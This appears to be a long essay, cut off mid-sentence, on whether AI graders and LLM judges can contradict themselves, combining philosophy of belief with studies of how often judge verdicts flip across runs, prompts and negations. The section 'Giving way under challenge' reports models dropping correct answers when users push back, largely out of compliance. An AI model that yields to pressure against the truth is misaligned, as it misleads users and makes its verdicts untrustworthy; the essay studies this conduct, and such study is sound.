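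Murray Shanahan makes a similar point about language models in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He defines an LLM, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. This function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in this "bare-bones" model but finds talk of its beliefs misleading, because we normally use the word for people and animals that act. He offers this as advice about using a word, not as a theory of what models really are. A reward model is also a function, though it returns a score instead of probabilities, so the advice seems to apply to it too.

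If rewording the prompt changes the score from 0.3 to −0.2, then, the two scores are two readings of an instrument. The inconsistency is still a defect, as it would be in a thermometer whose reading depended on who held it. The comparison may also extend to systems that produce sentences, since *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) connects the study of chatbots with the theory of how people learn from scientific instruments.

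### A single run as a speaker

According to Shanahan, an engineer turns the bare model into a conversational agent by adding two loops. The inner loop samples one token after another until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's turns and the agent's. An LLM judge's run is a short conversation of this kind, often with one turn on each side.

A judge can contradict itself within a single run. Suppose it writes that four days is too long to keep cooked rice and then ends with "acceptable". The first statement was part of its input when it produced the second. If a user asked which it meant, the judge could withdraw one statement or draw a distinction. At least outwardly, then, a run can exclude, deny and answer for claims while the conversation lasts.

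Monday's and Tuesday's runs share no text, so Tuesday's run has no access to Monday's verdict and can't stand by it or withdraw it. If each run is a separate speaker, the contradiction is a disagreement between two speakers. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this way of counting in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report that the literature tends to favour this kind of answer, though they add two candidates based on the persona a model adopts.

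Two runs of a judge seem to have a good deal in common, even though each run's own reasoning partly determines its verdict. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave two models cases such as a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. For each case they sampled five pieces of reasoning, and after each piece they asked several times for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed, but answers that followed one piece also helped to predict answers that followed another.

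Shanahan would still hesitate to say that a run believes its verdict in the full sense. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple conversational agent can't. He thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as engineers give such an agent images, web access, the ability to run code, or a body.

The best argument on a grader's behalf is that the prompt often contains what the grader has to check. A judge can check whether the rice reply mentions chilling by reading it, as a person would. It can't check that way whether four days is safe, but neither can most people who would answer the question. Goldstein and Levinstein argue more generally, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, that LLMs satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. Neither argument shows that a run has any commitment that outlasts its conversation.

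### The model behind the runs

If a single view lies behind both Monday's and Tuesday's verdicts, it must be in the model's weights. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests the weights may contain no such view, because a model begins with no commitment to a particular set of beliefs and its context determines the beliefs of a hypothetical author. Shanahan likewise describes models as playing a distribution of characters at once.

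Smolin and Wilder's main experiment suggests the opposite, at least for capable models. They asked each of nine models 16 questions about every case, with 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments). Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they inferred one number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly roughly 80–95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder don't claim that the number is a belief in the philosopher's sense, but the answers to separate prompts did reflect something stable.

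Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether this stable state ought to be coherent depends on the model's training. They distinguish an irrational system, which breaks norms that apply to it, from an arational one, such as a toaster, which isn't subject to them. Their argument starts from the idea that belief aims at truth. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake.

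A model that has only learned to continue text aims at prediction rather than truth. Its internal states are correct if they help it predict the text, and because the text is full of contradictions, these states can conflict without the model failing at its task. Hofweber and colleagues argue that further training can give the states the aim of truth, for example if people reward truthful answers. Contradictory states then violate the model's own standard, so the norm of coherence applies.

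They also define how strongly a model believes a claim p. They ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes and all the ways of saying no, and ignore evasive answers:

credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

The judge that answered "yes" to "acceptable?" with probability 0.8 and to "unacceptable?" with probability 0.6 has credences that add up to 1.4. Hofweber and colleagues use a proof by the philosopher James Joyce to explain what is wrong with this. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between the credences and the truth, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Compare the judge's credences with a coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4:

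- If the reply is acceptable, the judge scores 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 and the coherent pair scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.
- If it is unacceptable, the judge scores 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80 and the coherent pair scores 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72.

The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases, so a judge that aims at truth has a reason to prefer it even without more information about rice.

Under this definition, a judge with coherent credences can still return conflicting verdicts on repeated runs. For example, if its credences in two opposite verdicts are 0.8 and 0.2, and it samples its verdict from them, 32% of pairs of runs will conflict. If the credences add up to 1.4, the model itself is incoherent, which is a better reason to call it self-contradictory than conflicting runs are.

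The weakest part of the argument is the claim that human feedback aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the feedback may track only what raters believe to be true, but they point out that a similar worry applies to people, since perception might connect us only with how things appear. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human feedback rewards politeness towards users regardless of truth.

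That answer works better for a judge trained on checked answers than for one trained to reproduce preferences. If raters disagree about whether four-day-old rice is safe to eat, a model that captures their ratings has done what it was trained to do, even if its verdicts conflict. By the same reasoning, a reward model trained on preferences is arational. An outcome reward model, which is trained on correctness labels, has a better claim to aim at truth, though it still can't answer for its scores.

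### What models know about assertion

"The rice is safe, but I don't believe it is" could be true, because the speaker might be wrong about the rice. It is still absurd to assert, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. This is Moore's paradox. It is a useful test because a model could recognise a plain contradiction from the words alone, but to recognise this absurdity it has to connect the words with what asserting them requires of a speaker.

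Zheng, Cao and colleagues (*Assertion and Belief*, 2026) ran the test on 12 models: 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. For each of 200 propositions, they wrote a Moorean sentence ("p, but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ("p, but that's okay") and a contradiction ("p, but it isn't"). They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, as people do.

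The models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words. Paraphrasing the Moorean sentence rarely made it more acceptable. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so wasn't asserting it, acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning on and 40 with it off. The same change in context raised acceptance of the coherent sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

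Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. If a model interprets a sentence by considering when Robin would say it, the two sets of answers should agree.

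Suppose Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. When asked what she would say, most of the models predicted "it isn't safe" and ruled out "it's safe, but I don't believe it is". But when they were given that second sentence, many of the same models accepted that Robin might be in this situation. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting gave matching answers in all 12 situations, and reasoning made this mismatch more common. In the Qwen models and Haiku, more than 89% of the reasoning texts mentioned Moore by name.

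Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. In grading, this would mean that a judge can spot a contradiction in a text without treating its own verdicts as commitments. The evidence for extending the conclusion to grading is indirect, because the models judged Robin's statements and not their own. The test also used template sentences in English. Larger commercial models may behave differently, and it isn't clear how well people would do on the comparison between speaker and listener.

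### Giving way under challenge

A more direct test of answerability is to challenge a model's answer and see how it responds. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) did this with eight models and multiple-choice questions from five collections. The study recorded each model's answer and reasoning, then found another model that had answered differently. The first model's answer was right in about half of the cases.

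In the conversational version, the other model's answer appeared in the next turn as a challenge. In the judging version, the model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and judged which answer was more accurate. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| How the rival answer appeared | Switched to it (%) | Gave up a right answer (%) | Gave up a wrong answer (%) |
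| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side by side, with both sets of reasoning | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 |
| Next turn, with full reasoning | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Next turn, formal request, answer only | 24.1 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Next turn, "Are you sure? I think the answer is X" | 53.8 | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| Next turn, "The answer should be X" | 84.5 | 75.7 | 92.9 |

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when a user presented it as a challenge than when they compared the two answers side by side. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which adopted it 37.6% of the time when challenged and 46.1% of the time in the comparison. A judge that prefers its first answer in a comparison may therefore abandon it when a user presents the same rival answer.

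A withdrawal of this kind may show a commitment or only compliance. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes two ideas of commitment in research on software agents, one as an agent's persistence in its own intentions and the other as a relation between agents. Giving up a verdict under challenge could express either kind of commitment, but only if the speaker would have kept the verdict without a good reason to drop it, and if dropping it changes what else she is prepared to say.

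There is some sign of the first. The models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones in every condition, and were persuaded more often by fuller reasoning than by partial reasoning. In a sample of 319 cases that another model scored for quality, successful rebuttals tended to be better argued than the original answers.

But the models seem mostly to be complying. "The answer should be X" contains no reasoning, and it got them to change their answers far more often than a full argument did. It also gives them no more evidence than the formal request with only the answer, yet the rate of change rose from 24.1% with that request to 84.5%. When models give up 92.9% of their wrong answers and 75.7% of their right ones, a withdrawal is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

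The study measured only the final choice, so it doesn't show whether dropping an answer changed anything else. A judge that withdraws "acceptable" because four days is too long should also fail a reply that recommends five days, and a follow-up could test this. Kim and Khashabi noticed in their logs that the models seldom apologised, and instead bent or discarded their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. Other limits are that the models are now more than a year old and that the weaker ones tended to face stronger opponents. Each final answer also had to be a single letter, so a new answer had to replace the old one, whether or not the model would otherwise have dropped it.

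### Whether an AI can contradict itself at all

Michael Pakaluk, a professor at the Catholic University of America, would say that these experiments look for something an AI can't do. In a talk in Rome in June 2026, Pakaluk (2026), in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts two views of contradiction. In the modern view, a contradiction is a fault in a system, which someone has to repair. In the classical view, which he traces to Socrates and Plato, discovering one should affect the person who holds it and may change that person's life. He gives six considerations, each of which also shows something an AI lacks:

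1. A contradiction is ugly and shameful, like singing out of tune. An AI can't discern beauty and belongs to no community before which it could feel shame.
2. Nothing can stand on a contradiction, just as a statue can't stand on a badly made base. But an AI will affirm one as a step in a discussion if a user requires it.
3. A person who contradicts himself on an important matter shows that he lacked self-knowledge and was boasting. An AI has no difference between what it senses about itself and how it represents itself.
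4. A contradiction can run through someone's whole life and make it senseless. An AI has no life of this kind, only separate sessions.
5. Reason exists to reach truth, so accepting a contradiction lets falsehood into it. An AI has no such purpose, only the goal of predicting the next token.
6. Truthful assertion depends on the law of contradiction, so someone who asserts a contradiction undoes himself as a thinking being. Prompts can lead an AI to assert one just to show that nothing makes it avoid them.

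The considerations about shame, character and a whole life explain how a contradiction can harm a person, but they don't show that only someone who can be harmed in this way can contradict himself. A shameless man who says both that the rice is safe and that it isn't has still contradicted himself. An AI's willingness to affirm contradictions on request shows only that some of its sentences aren't sincere assertions. A logic teacher who writes "snow is white and snow is not white" on the board for a lesson still makes sincere assertions at other times.

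The claim about purpose is the easiest to dispute. Models are first trained to predict the next token, but developers can then reward correct answers, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that this makes the model aim at truth. A critic could still object that an AI has no intentions and so can't assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies that even if we call an AI's speech "quasi-assertion", arguments of this kind don't by themselves show that it is an inhuman form of communication.

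Pakaluk's remark about separate sessions is harder to answer. Telling an LLM judge that its verdicts conflict does not change its weights, so it may give the next user the same conflicting verdicts. An engineer could store earlier verdicts and supply them to later runs, but then the commitment would depend on the system around the model.

### Who has to resolve the conflict

The deployed system, the fourth candidate, can meet all six conditions because it includes people. A company that runs a moderation service can say what "acceptable" means, keep a record of its verdicts, hear appeals and withdraw mistaken verdicts. It also acts on its verdicts by removing a reply or leaving it up. If the company tells a developer that the rice reply is acceptable and later, by the same standard, that it isn't, it has contradicted itself, even if two different models produced the verdicts.

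On Brandom's account, a company can commit itself to a claim even if it has no beliefs, as long as others can hold it to what it has asserted. The judge model can't create this commitment alone, since printing "acceptable" binds the company only if the company has adopted the model's verdicts as its own.

On all these views, people have to resolve the conflict, but the views differ on who should do it. If the grader is an instrument, it falls to whoever relies on its readings. They can test the grader on replies whose quality is already known, take more readings, or have it repaired, but asking which verdict it meant wouldn't help. If each run is a separate speaker, someone outside the two runs has to decide between them, because a third run asked to explain the difference would only give a third opinion.

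If Hofweber and colleagues are right that a model trained for truthfulness ought to be coherent, incoherent credences are a defect for its developer to correct. The model can't be expected to do this itself because, in their view, present models don't revise beliefs in response to evidence, and retraining is a change that someone else makes to the model. Pakaluk locates the contradiction in a person, since a user who accepts both of the judge's verdicts on the rice holds two conflicting beliefs and has to give one up.

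If the verdict belongs to the deployed system, the operator must withdraw one of the two verdicts and deal with its consequences. The rice reply may already be in a training set as a good example, or have counted against a model on a leaderboard, and nobody outside the company is likely to know where to look for these effects.

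## Measuring how often a verdict changes when nothing else does

An operator has to know about two conflicting verdicts before it can withdraw one of them. If the judge grades each output only once, the operator won't find a conflict until someone gives the judge the same case again.

### How to run the test

To test a judge on the rice reply, an engineer submits the same saved text on every run. If a chatbot wrote a new reply each time, the results would mix the chatbot's variation with the judge's. She also fixes the prompt's wording, the order of any replies in it, the verdict format, the model version, and settings such as temperature. Then she runs the judge N times on each reply and keeps every verdict, grouped by reply.

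An average over many replies doesn't show whether the changed verdicts are concentrated in a few replies or spread across all of them. Suppose that 5% of all verdicts on 100 replies differ from the usual verdict for that reply. The judge might give each verdict about half the time on ten of the replies and be consistent on the rest, in which case a person could review those ten. Or it might give the unusual verdict once in 20 runs on every reply, which leaves no small group to review.

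Stored answers and missing verdicts can both spoil the test. Ayyagari (2026) points out in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that a cloud service may store its answer to a request and return it when the same request arrives again, which makes a judge look steadier than it is. Ayyagari didn't switch this off, and so treats the measured rates as lower bounds. In an early trial, about 24% of the responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had no readable verdict because the text reached the length limit before giving one. Ayyagari left those runs out of the count and later made the judges fill in a fixed form, which almost eliminated the failures.

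A judge that gives the same verdict on every run may still give a different one later. After five identical verdicts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the chance that the next run differs extends up to about 43%. The upper limit falls to 28% after ten identical verdicts and 7% after fifty.

A scalar reward model hardly needs this test, so the studies below are all about LLM judges.

### Two measures called "flip rate"

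Suppose that N runs on one item return the possible verdicts n₁, n₂, … times. Then:

flip rate = 1 − (largest of the n's)/N

disagreement rate = (pairs of runs with different verdicts)/(all pairs of runs), where N runs make N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

If the rice reply passes in 43 of 50 runs and fails in 7, the flip rate is 14%. Of the 1,225 pairs of runs, 43 × 7 = 301 have one pass and one failure, so the disagreement rate is about 25%. For independent runs with flip rate m, the formula 2m(1 − m) gives 24% when m = 0.14. If only two verdicts are possible, the flip rate can be calculated from the disagreement rate d as m = (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2.

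Papers use "flip rate" for two different measures. Yagubyan reports the share of runs whose verdict differs from the majority verdict, while Ayyagari reports the share of pairs of runs whose verdicts differ from each other, so their figures can't be compared directly.

The conversion works for a single question but not for an average across questions. Yagubyan's mean flip rate is 13.6%, which the formula would convert to about 24%. Applying the formula to each question in the published results and then averaging gives only about 18%, or up to 21% if the minority verdicts were evenly split between two alternatives. The average is lower because the flips are concentrated in a few questions, and when a question's verdicts are already almost evenly split, more flips add little disagreement.

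### Verdicts from judges that sample

Yagubyan tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 tasks. Each judge compared two answers per task 50 times at temperature 1, returning "A", "B" or "tie" each time. The mean flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. The verdict never flipped on eight tasks for one judge and ten for the other, while on eight tasks for each judge it flipped more than 20% of the time.

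The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where the most common verdict, "tie", came up in 44% of the runs. A flip rate above 50% is possible only because there were three verdicts, though Yagubyan describes this one as worse than an even split. Two runs on this question would disagree between 61% and 66% of the time, depending on how the remaining runs divided between the other two verdicts. Three equally likely verdicts would give the maximum, 67%.

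These comparisons were deliberately difficult. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and when the judges scored them separately, they averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The scores also varied between runs, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, several times the average gap between the two answers. With a pass mark near 9, many of these answers would have passed on one run and failed on the next.

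Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers, which is a flaw if the aim is to change nothing between runs. Suppose the invented judge comparing the two rice replies runs at temperature 0 and always picks whichever comes first. It never flips if the order is fixed. But if a coin toss decides the order before each run, the four-day reply wins about half the time and the flip rate approaches 50%, even though the judge's own behavior isn't random.

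It is unclear how much this affects the 13.6%, because the paper uses "A" both for the answer in first place and for GPT-4o-mini's answer. On either reading, mixing the two orders can raise the expected flip rate but can't lower it, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on how often these judges changed their verdicts when nothing else changed.

The runs at temperature 0 suggest that answer order could have a large effect on one of the judges. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only to 7.9%. All of GPT-4.1-mini's flips were on seven of the 29 questions, so its flip rate on those seven averaged about 33%. If Yagubyan shuffled the answers in these runs too, a judge that always picked the first answer would average about 38% over ten runs. Position bias on a few close questions could therefore explain most of GPT-4.1-mini's remaining flips, without the irregularities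 in OpenAI's service that Yagubyan suspects. Sorting the runs by answer order would show which explanation is right.

Open models also disagree with themselves when they sample. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three of them (Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B) three times on each item of several benchmarks. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

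α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(expected disagreement).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a judge assigns verdicts at random but calls 95% of summaries accurate, two runs will agree 90.5% of the time, so observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

On SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with an article, the alphas were 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. Chance disagreement can't exceed 50% when there are two possible verdicts, so these alphas correspond to disagreement rates of at most about 34%, 19% and 11%.

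The models were less consistent on MT-Bench, where they chose between two conversations or called a tie, with alphas of 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In each of the other cases, at least two of the three pairs of runs differed, so its disagreement rate was at least about 26%. Stability also depended on the criterion. On a third benchmark, where the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly steady on coherence and factual consistency but very unsteady on fluency.

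An earlier study, *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024), used a different statistic, McDonald's omega. Psychologists use it to estimate how much of the variation in a set of test scores reflects something the scores have in common. Three small open models chose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times with a different random seed each time. With sampling on, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

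Omega doesn't convert into a disagreement rate, and it describes the combined result of all 100 runs, not the reliability of a single verdict. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also counted every response without a choice as the same verdict, which makes the judges look more consistent than they were. The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the values themselves. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 made one judge more consistent on all three benchmarks but another less consistent on all three.

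### Verdicts at temperature zero

Ayyagari tested how much judges' verdicts still vary when the model version is fixed and the temperature is set to 0. Four judges, all run on one Google cloud platform, graded stored answers from ten models, ten times each. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer alone, and Ayyagari counted how often the scores changed which of two models was ahead.

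| Judge | Arena-Hard: run pairs that differ | AlpacaEval 2: run pairs that differ | MT-Bench, first turn: change of leader | Changes in the highest-ranked group on Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | Top five differs in 36–56% of run pairs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | Top three differs in 51–62%, top five in 38% |
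| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% | Top five differs in 53% |

On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those comparisons 39.6% of run pairs disagreed. Multiplying the two rates gives its overall figure of 4.94%. That converts to a flip rate of roughly 3.5% in Yagubyan's measure, which is between the temperature-zero figures for the two OpenAI judges.

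All four judges had similar disagreement rates, between 34% and 40%, on items where their verdict changed at least once. This similarity is less informative than it looks, because if one verdict appears in *a* of the ten runs and another in the rest, *a*(10 − *a*) of the 45 pairs of runs disagree. That is 20% when one run differs from the other nine and 56% when the runs split evenly, with an average of about 41% over all possible splits. The judges differ mainly in how many items their verdicts change on, and that number rises with the number of runs because a rare verdict has more chances to appear.

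Gemini's ranking of the ten models barely changed between runs. The same models were in its top three and top five every time, and no model went from beating the old GPT-4 model overall to losing to it. For a verdict that is either a win or a loss, the variance between runs is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.025 here. A model's win rate over 500 prompts therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.025/500), or 0.7 percentage points. Most of the models were further apart than this, so their order rarely changed. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B were closer, with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and Gemini put them in the opposite order in four of the ten runs.

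The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty than the judge does. A win rate near 50% would vary across different sets of 500 prompts with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Ayyagari estimated that even a perfectly repeatable judge would leave five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in the Arena-Hard ranking statistically unresolved, and that variation between runs added at most one more.

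Not every judge's ranking was stable, as the last column of the table shows. Every judge always put the same model first, but Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the run pairs. Even Haiku's very rare flips changed its top five, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

Averaging also doesn't help someone who relies on individual verdicts. In ten runs, Gemini's verdict changed at least once on about 625 of the 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons. If a developer used one run to choose training examples, nobody could tell from the stored verdicts which examples another run would have rejected.

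The size of the gap between judges is uncertain. Haiku's steadiness might come partly from the cloud service returning stored answers, and Ayyagari didn't measure how often this happened for each judge. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform accepts, and a larger one might have made it more or less steady. All of these judges now have successors, and the figures for one version are a poor guide to how steady the next will be. Sonnet 4.6's verdicts changed less often than Sonnet 4.5's on Arena-Hard, but its leader changed more often on MT-Bench.

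### Judges that gave the same verdict every time

Some tests have found no changes. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo a question, a correct reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and asked whether the chatbot's answer was true or false. When they repeated the test five times at temperature 0, the verdicts stayed consistent, although the explanations varied. They give no figure for this, and five runs would miss many rare changes. A judge with a 10% chance of giving the other verdict on each run would give the same verdict all five times in 59% of such tests.

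The task probably explains much of the difference from Ayyagari's results. A judge given the correct answer mostly has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, and one verdict is usually much more likely than the other. When a judge chooses between two good essays, it has no correct answer to compare them with.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found a similar contrast with sampling on. The three judges scored 0.42 to 0.80 when choosing the best of five answers, but about 0.99 when they had a reference answer and only had to say "correct" or "incorrect". In the rice example, a judge whose prompt includes the official storage limit of four days should rate "up to four days" more consistently than one that has to decide whether the advice is good.

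How close the alternatives are also affects how consistent the judges are. In Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's main test, judges were less reliable on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, than on the much harder BIG-Bench Hard at every temperature above 0. All five answers to a typical SQuAD question were correct, while all five answers to a typical BIG-Bench Hard question were wrong. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty attribute the lower reliability on SQuAD to the difficulty of ranking several correct answers.

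Ayyagari's early trials also suggest that a judge's low disagreement rate may depend as much on the answers being compared as on the judge. When Haiku compared two neighbouring Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, 2.9% of run pairs disagreed, about 22 times the rate in the main study. The main study compared answers from ten newer models with answers from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and many of those contests were probably one-sided. Ayyagari also changed the verdict format between the early trials and the main study, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

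The kind of question also seems to matter. In Yagubyan's test, both judges flipped less than 5% of the time on knowledge questions and role-play, but 39% and 22% of the time on coding. The test had only two to four questions of each kind, so the ranking of the categories could easily change in a larger one.

### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature 0, identical probabilities would produce identical text, so if the text differs, the probabilities must have changed. Ayyagari takes three possible causes from earlier work.

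Rounding is the simplest reason a verdict can change when the input doesn't. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives the same result. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A cloud service usually processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

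The second possible cause affects models with a "mixture of experts" design, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. If too many tokens in a batch are sent to the same subnetwork, some have to go elsewhere. The verdict on the rice reply could then depend on which other customers' requests were in the batch. Finally, the service may run the same request on different generations of hardware at different times.

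A tiny change in a probability matters only if two tokens are almost tied for most likely. But a judge that explains itself before giving its verdict generates hundreds of tokens, and one different word early on can lead to a different argument. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of changing, about 26% of explanations would diverge somewhere within 300 tokens. Most of those that diverged could still reach the same verdict, as they did in Badshah and Sajjad's test. The verdict would change mainly where the case was close enough for a different argument to decide it.

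The order of operations can affect how a computer rounds numbers, and the repeated runs show that judges on a cloud service vary at temperature 0. These studies don't establish that rounding differences cause this variation. Ayyagari could see only the service's inputs and outputs, and calls all three causes hypotheses.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's judges, which ran on the researchers' own two graphics cards, scored a perfect 1.0 at temperature 0 on every benchmark. This fits the idea that shared servers introduce the variation. But these judges were also much smaller than Ayyagari's, so model size could matter too. A cleaner test would be to run one open model on one machine, first with the rice prompt alone and then in batches with other prompts.

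The problem extends beyond grading. Ayyagari cites Atil and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of five models on ordinary tasks could differ by up to 15% between runs with supposedly deterministic settings.

### How often people reverse themselves

A disagreement rate of 5% or 20% is hard to judge without knowing how often a person would reverse a verdict on a second look. Yagubyan compares the judges' 86% consistency at temperature 1 with the 81% agreement between people in the MT-Bench study, but the 86% is the average share of runs that return the majority verdict. The share of run pairs that agree is closer to what the 81% measures. It is about 79–82%, so the judges' apparent advantage disappears.

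There is a more basic mismatch, because the human figure compares one person with another. If Anna always passes the four-day rice reply and Ben always fails it, they never agree, yet neither ever changes a verdict. Suppose more generally that Anna would pass a reply with probability p and Ben with probability q. Then:

disagreement between Anna and Ben = average of their disagreement with themselves + (p − q)².

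The last term is never negative, so if each verdict is independent, people disagree with themselves no more often, on average, than they disagree with each other. If people agree with each other 81% of the time, they therefore disagree with themselves at most 19% of the time. The true rate could be close to zero if nearly all the disagreement between people comes from settled differences of opinion.

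The same caution applies to Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures for MT-Bench, where Qwen's alpha with itself (0.56) was higher than the alpha between human raters (0.48). They note that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no repeated ratings by the same person, although such ratings are routinely reported in fields such as essay marking and clinical diagnosis. They want benchmark builders to collect them, and they treat human self-consistency as an upper bound on what to expect from an LLM judge. This bound makes more sense as a limit on how closely a judge can match human labels, because no judge can consistently match labels that the same people would change the next time. It seems wrong as a limit on repeatability, since a scalar reward model's scores are already more repeatable than any person's could be.

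Testing people is also harder than rerunning a program. A rater who sees the rice reply again after five minutes will probably remember her first verdict and repeat it. After a month she may have forgotten it, but she may also have changed her standard, and then a different verdict wouldn't contradict the first. A fair test would mix the repeated replies in with new ones, wait long enough for the rater to forget, and give her the same written standard both times. It would also give people and the judge the same replies, because Yagubyan's closely matched answers might lead people to change their verdicts too.

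## Measuring how often a verdict changes with negation, order, scale or wording

A judge that returns the same answer on every run may still return "yes" to both "Is this reply acceptable?" and "Is this reply unacceptable?" Repeating one prompt can't reveal this contradiction, so an engineer has to change the prompt in a way that has a known correct effect. Negating the question should reverse the answer, while swapping the order of two replies, changing the rating scale or rephrasing the instructions should not change the verdict.

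### A question and its negation

Asking a grader a question and its negation is the closest test of whether it affirms two contradictory verdicts. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on eight models that judge images. Text-to-image models generated the images from prompts, many of which ruled something out, as in "a non-wooden bench". For each of 600 images, three people said whether each object was there and whether each property held ("Is the bench wooden?"). The judges answered the same questions, then answered those about forbidden properties again in negated form ("Is the bench non-wooden?").

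A judge that understands both questions should reverse its answer every time. The percentages below cover only the properties that a prompt had ruled out.

| Judge | Answers reversed (%) | Average distance of the two "yes" probabilities from a sum of 1 | κ with people, plain questions | κ with people, negated questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAScore | 80.0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.5 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
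| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.9 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.1 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| InternVL3-8B | 46.7 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| mPLUG | 46.3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.7 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer to both questions 22.5% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 59.3% of the time. A judge that chose every answer by tossing a fair coin would reverse half of them, and three of the eight judges did worse. Larger models were not reliably better, since the largest InternVL model reversed fewer answers than the 8-billion-parameter version.

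The second column of figures shows the results of the coherence test from the rice example, where the sum of the hypothetical judge's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.4. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average difference was larger than 0.4.

The last two columns give Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after allowing for chance:

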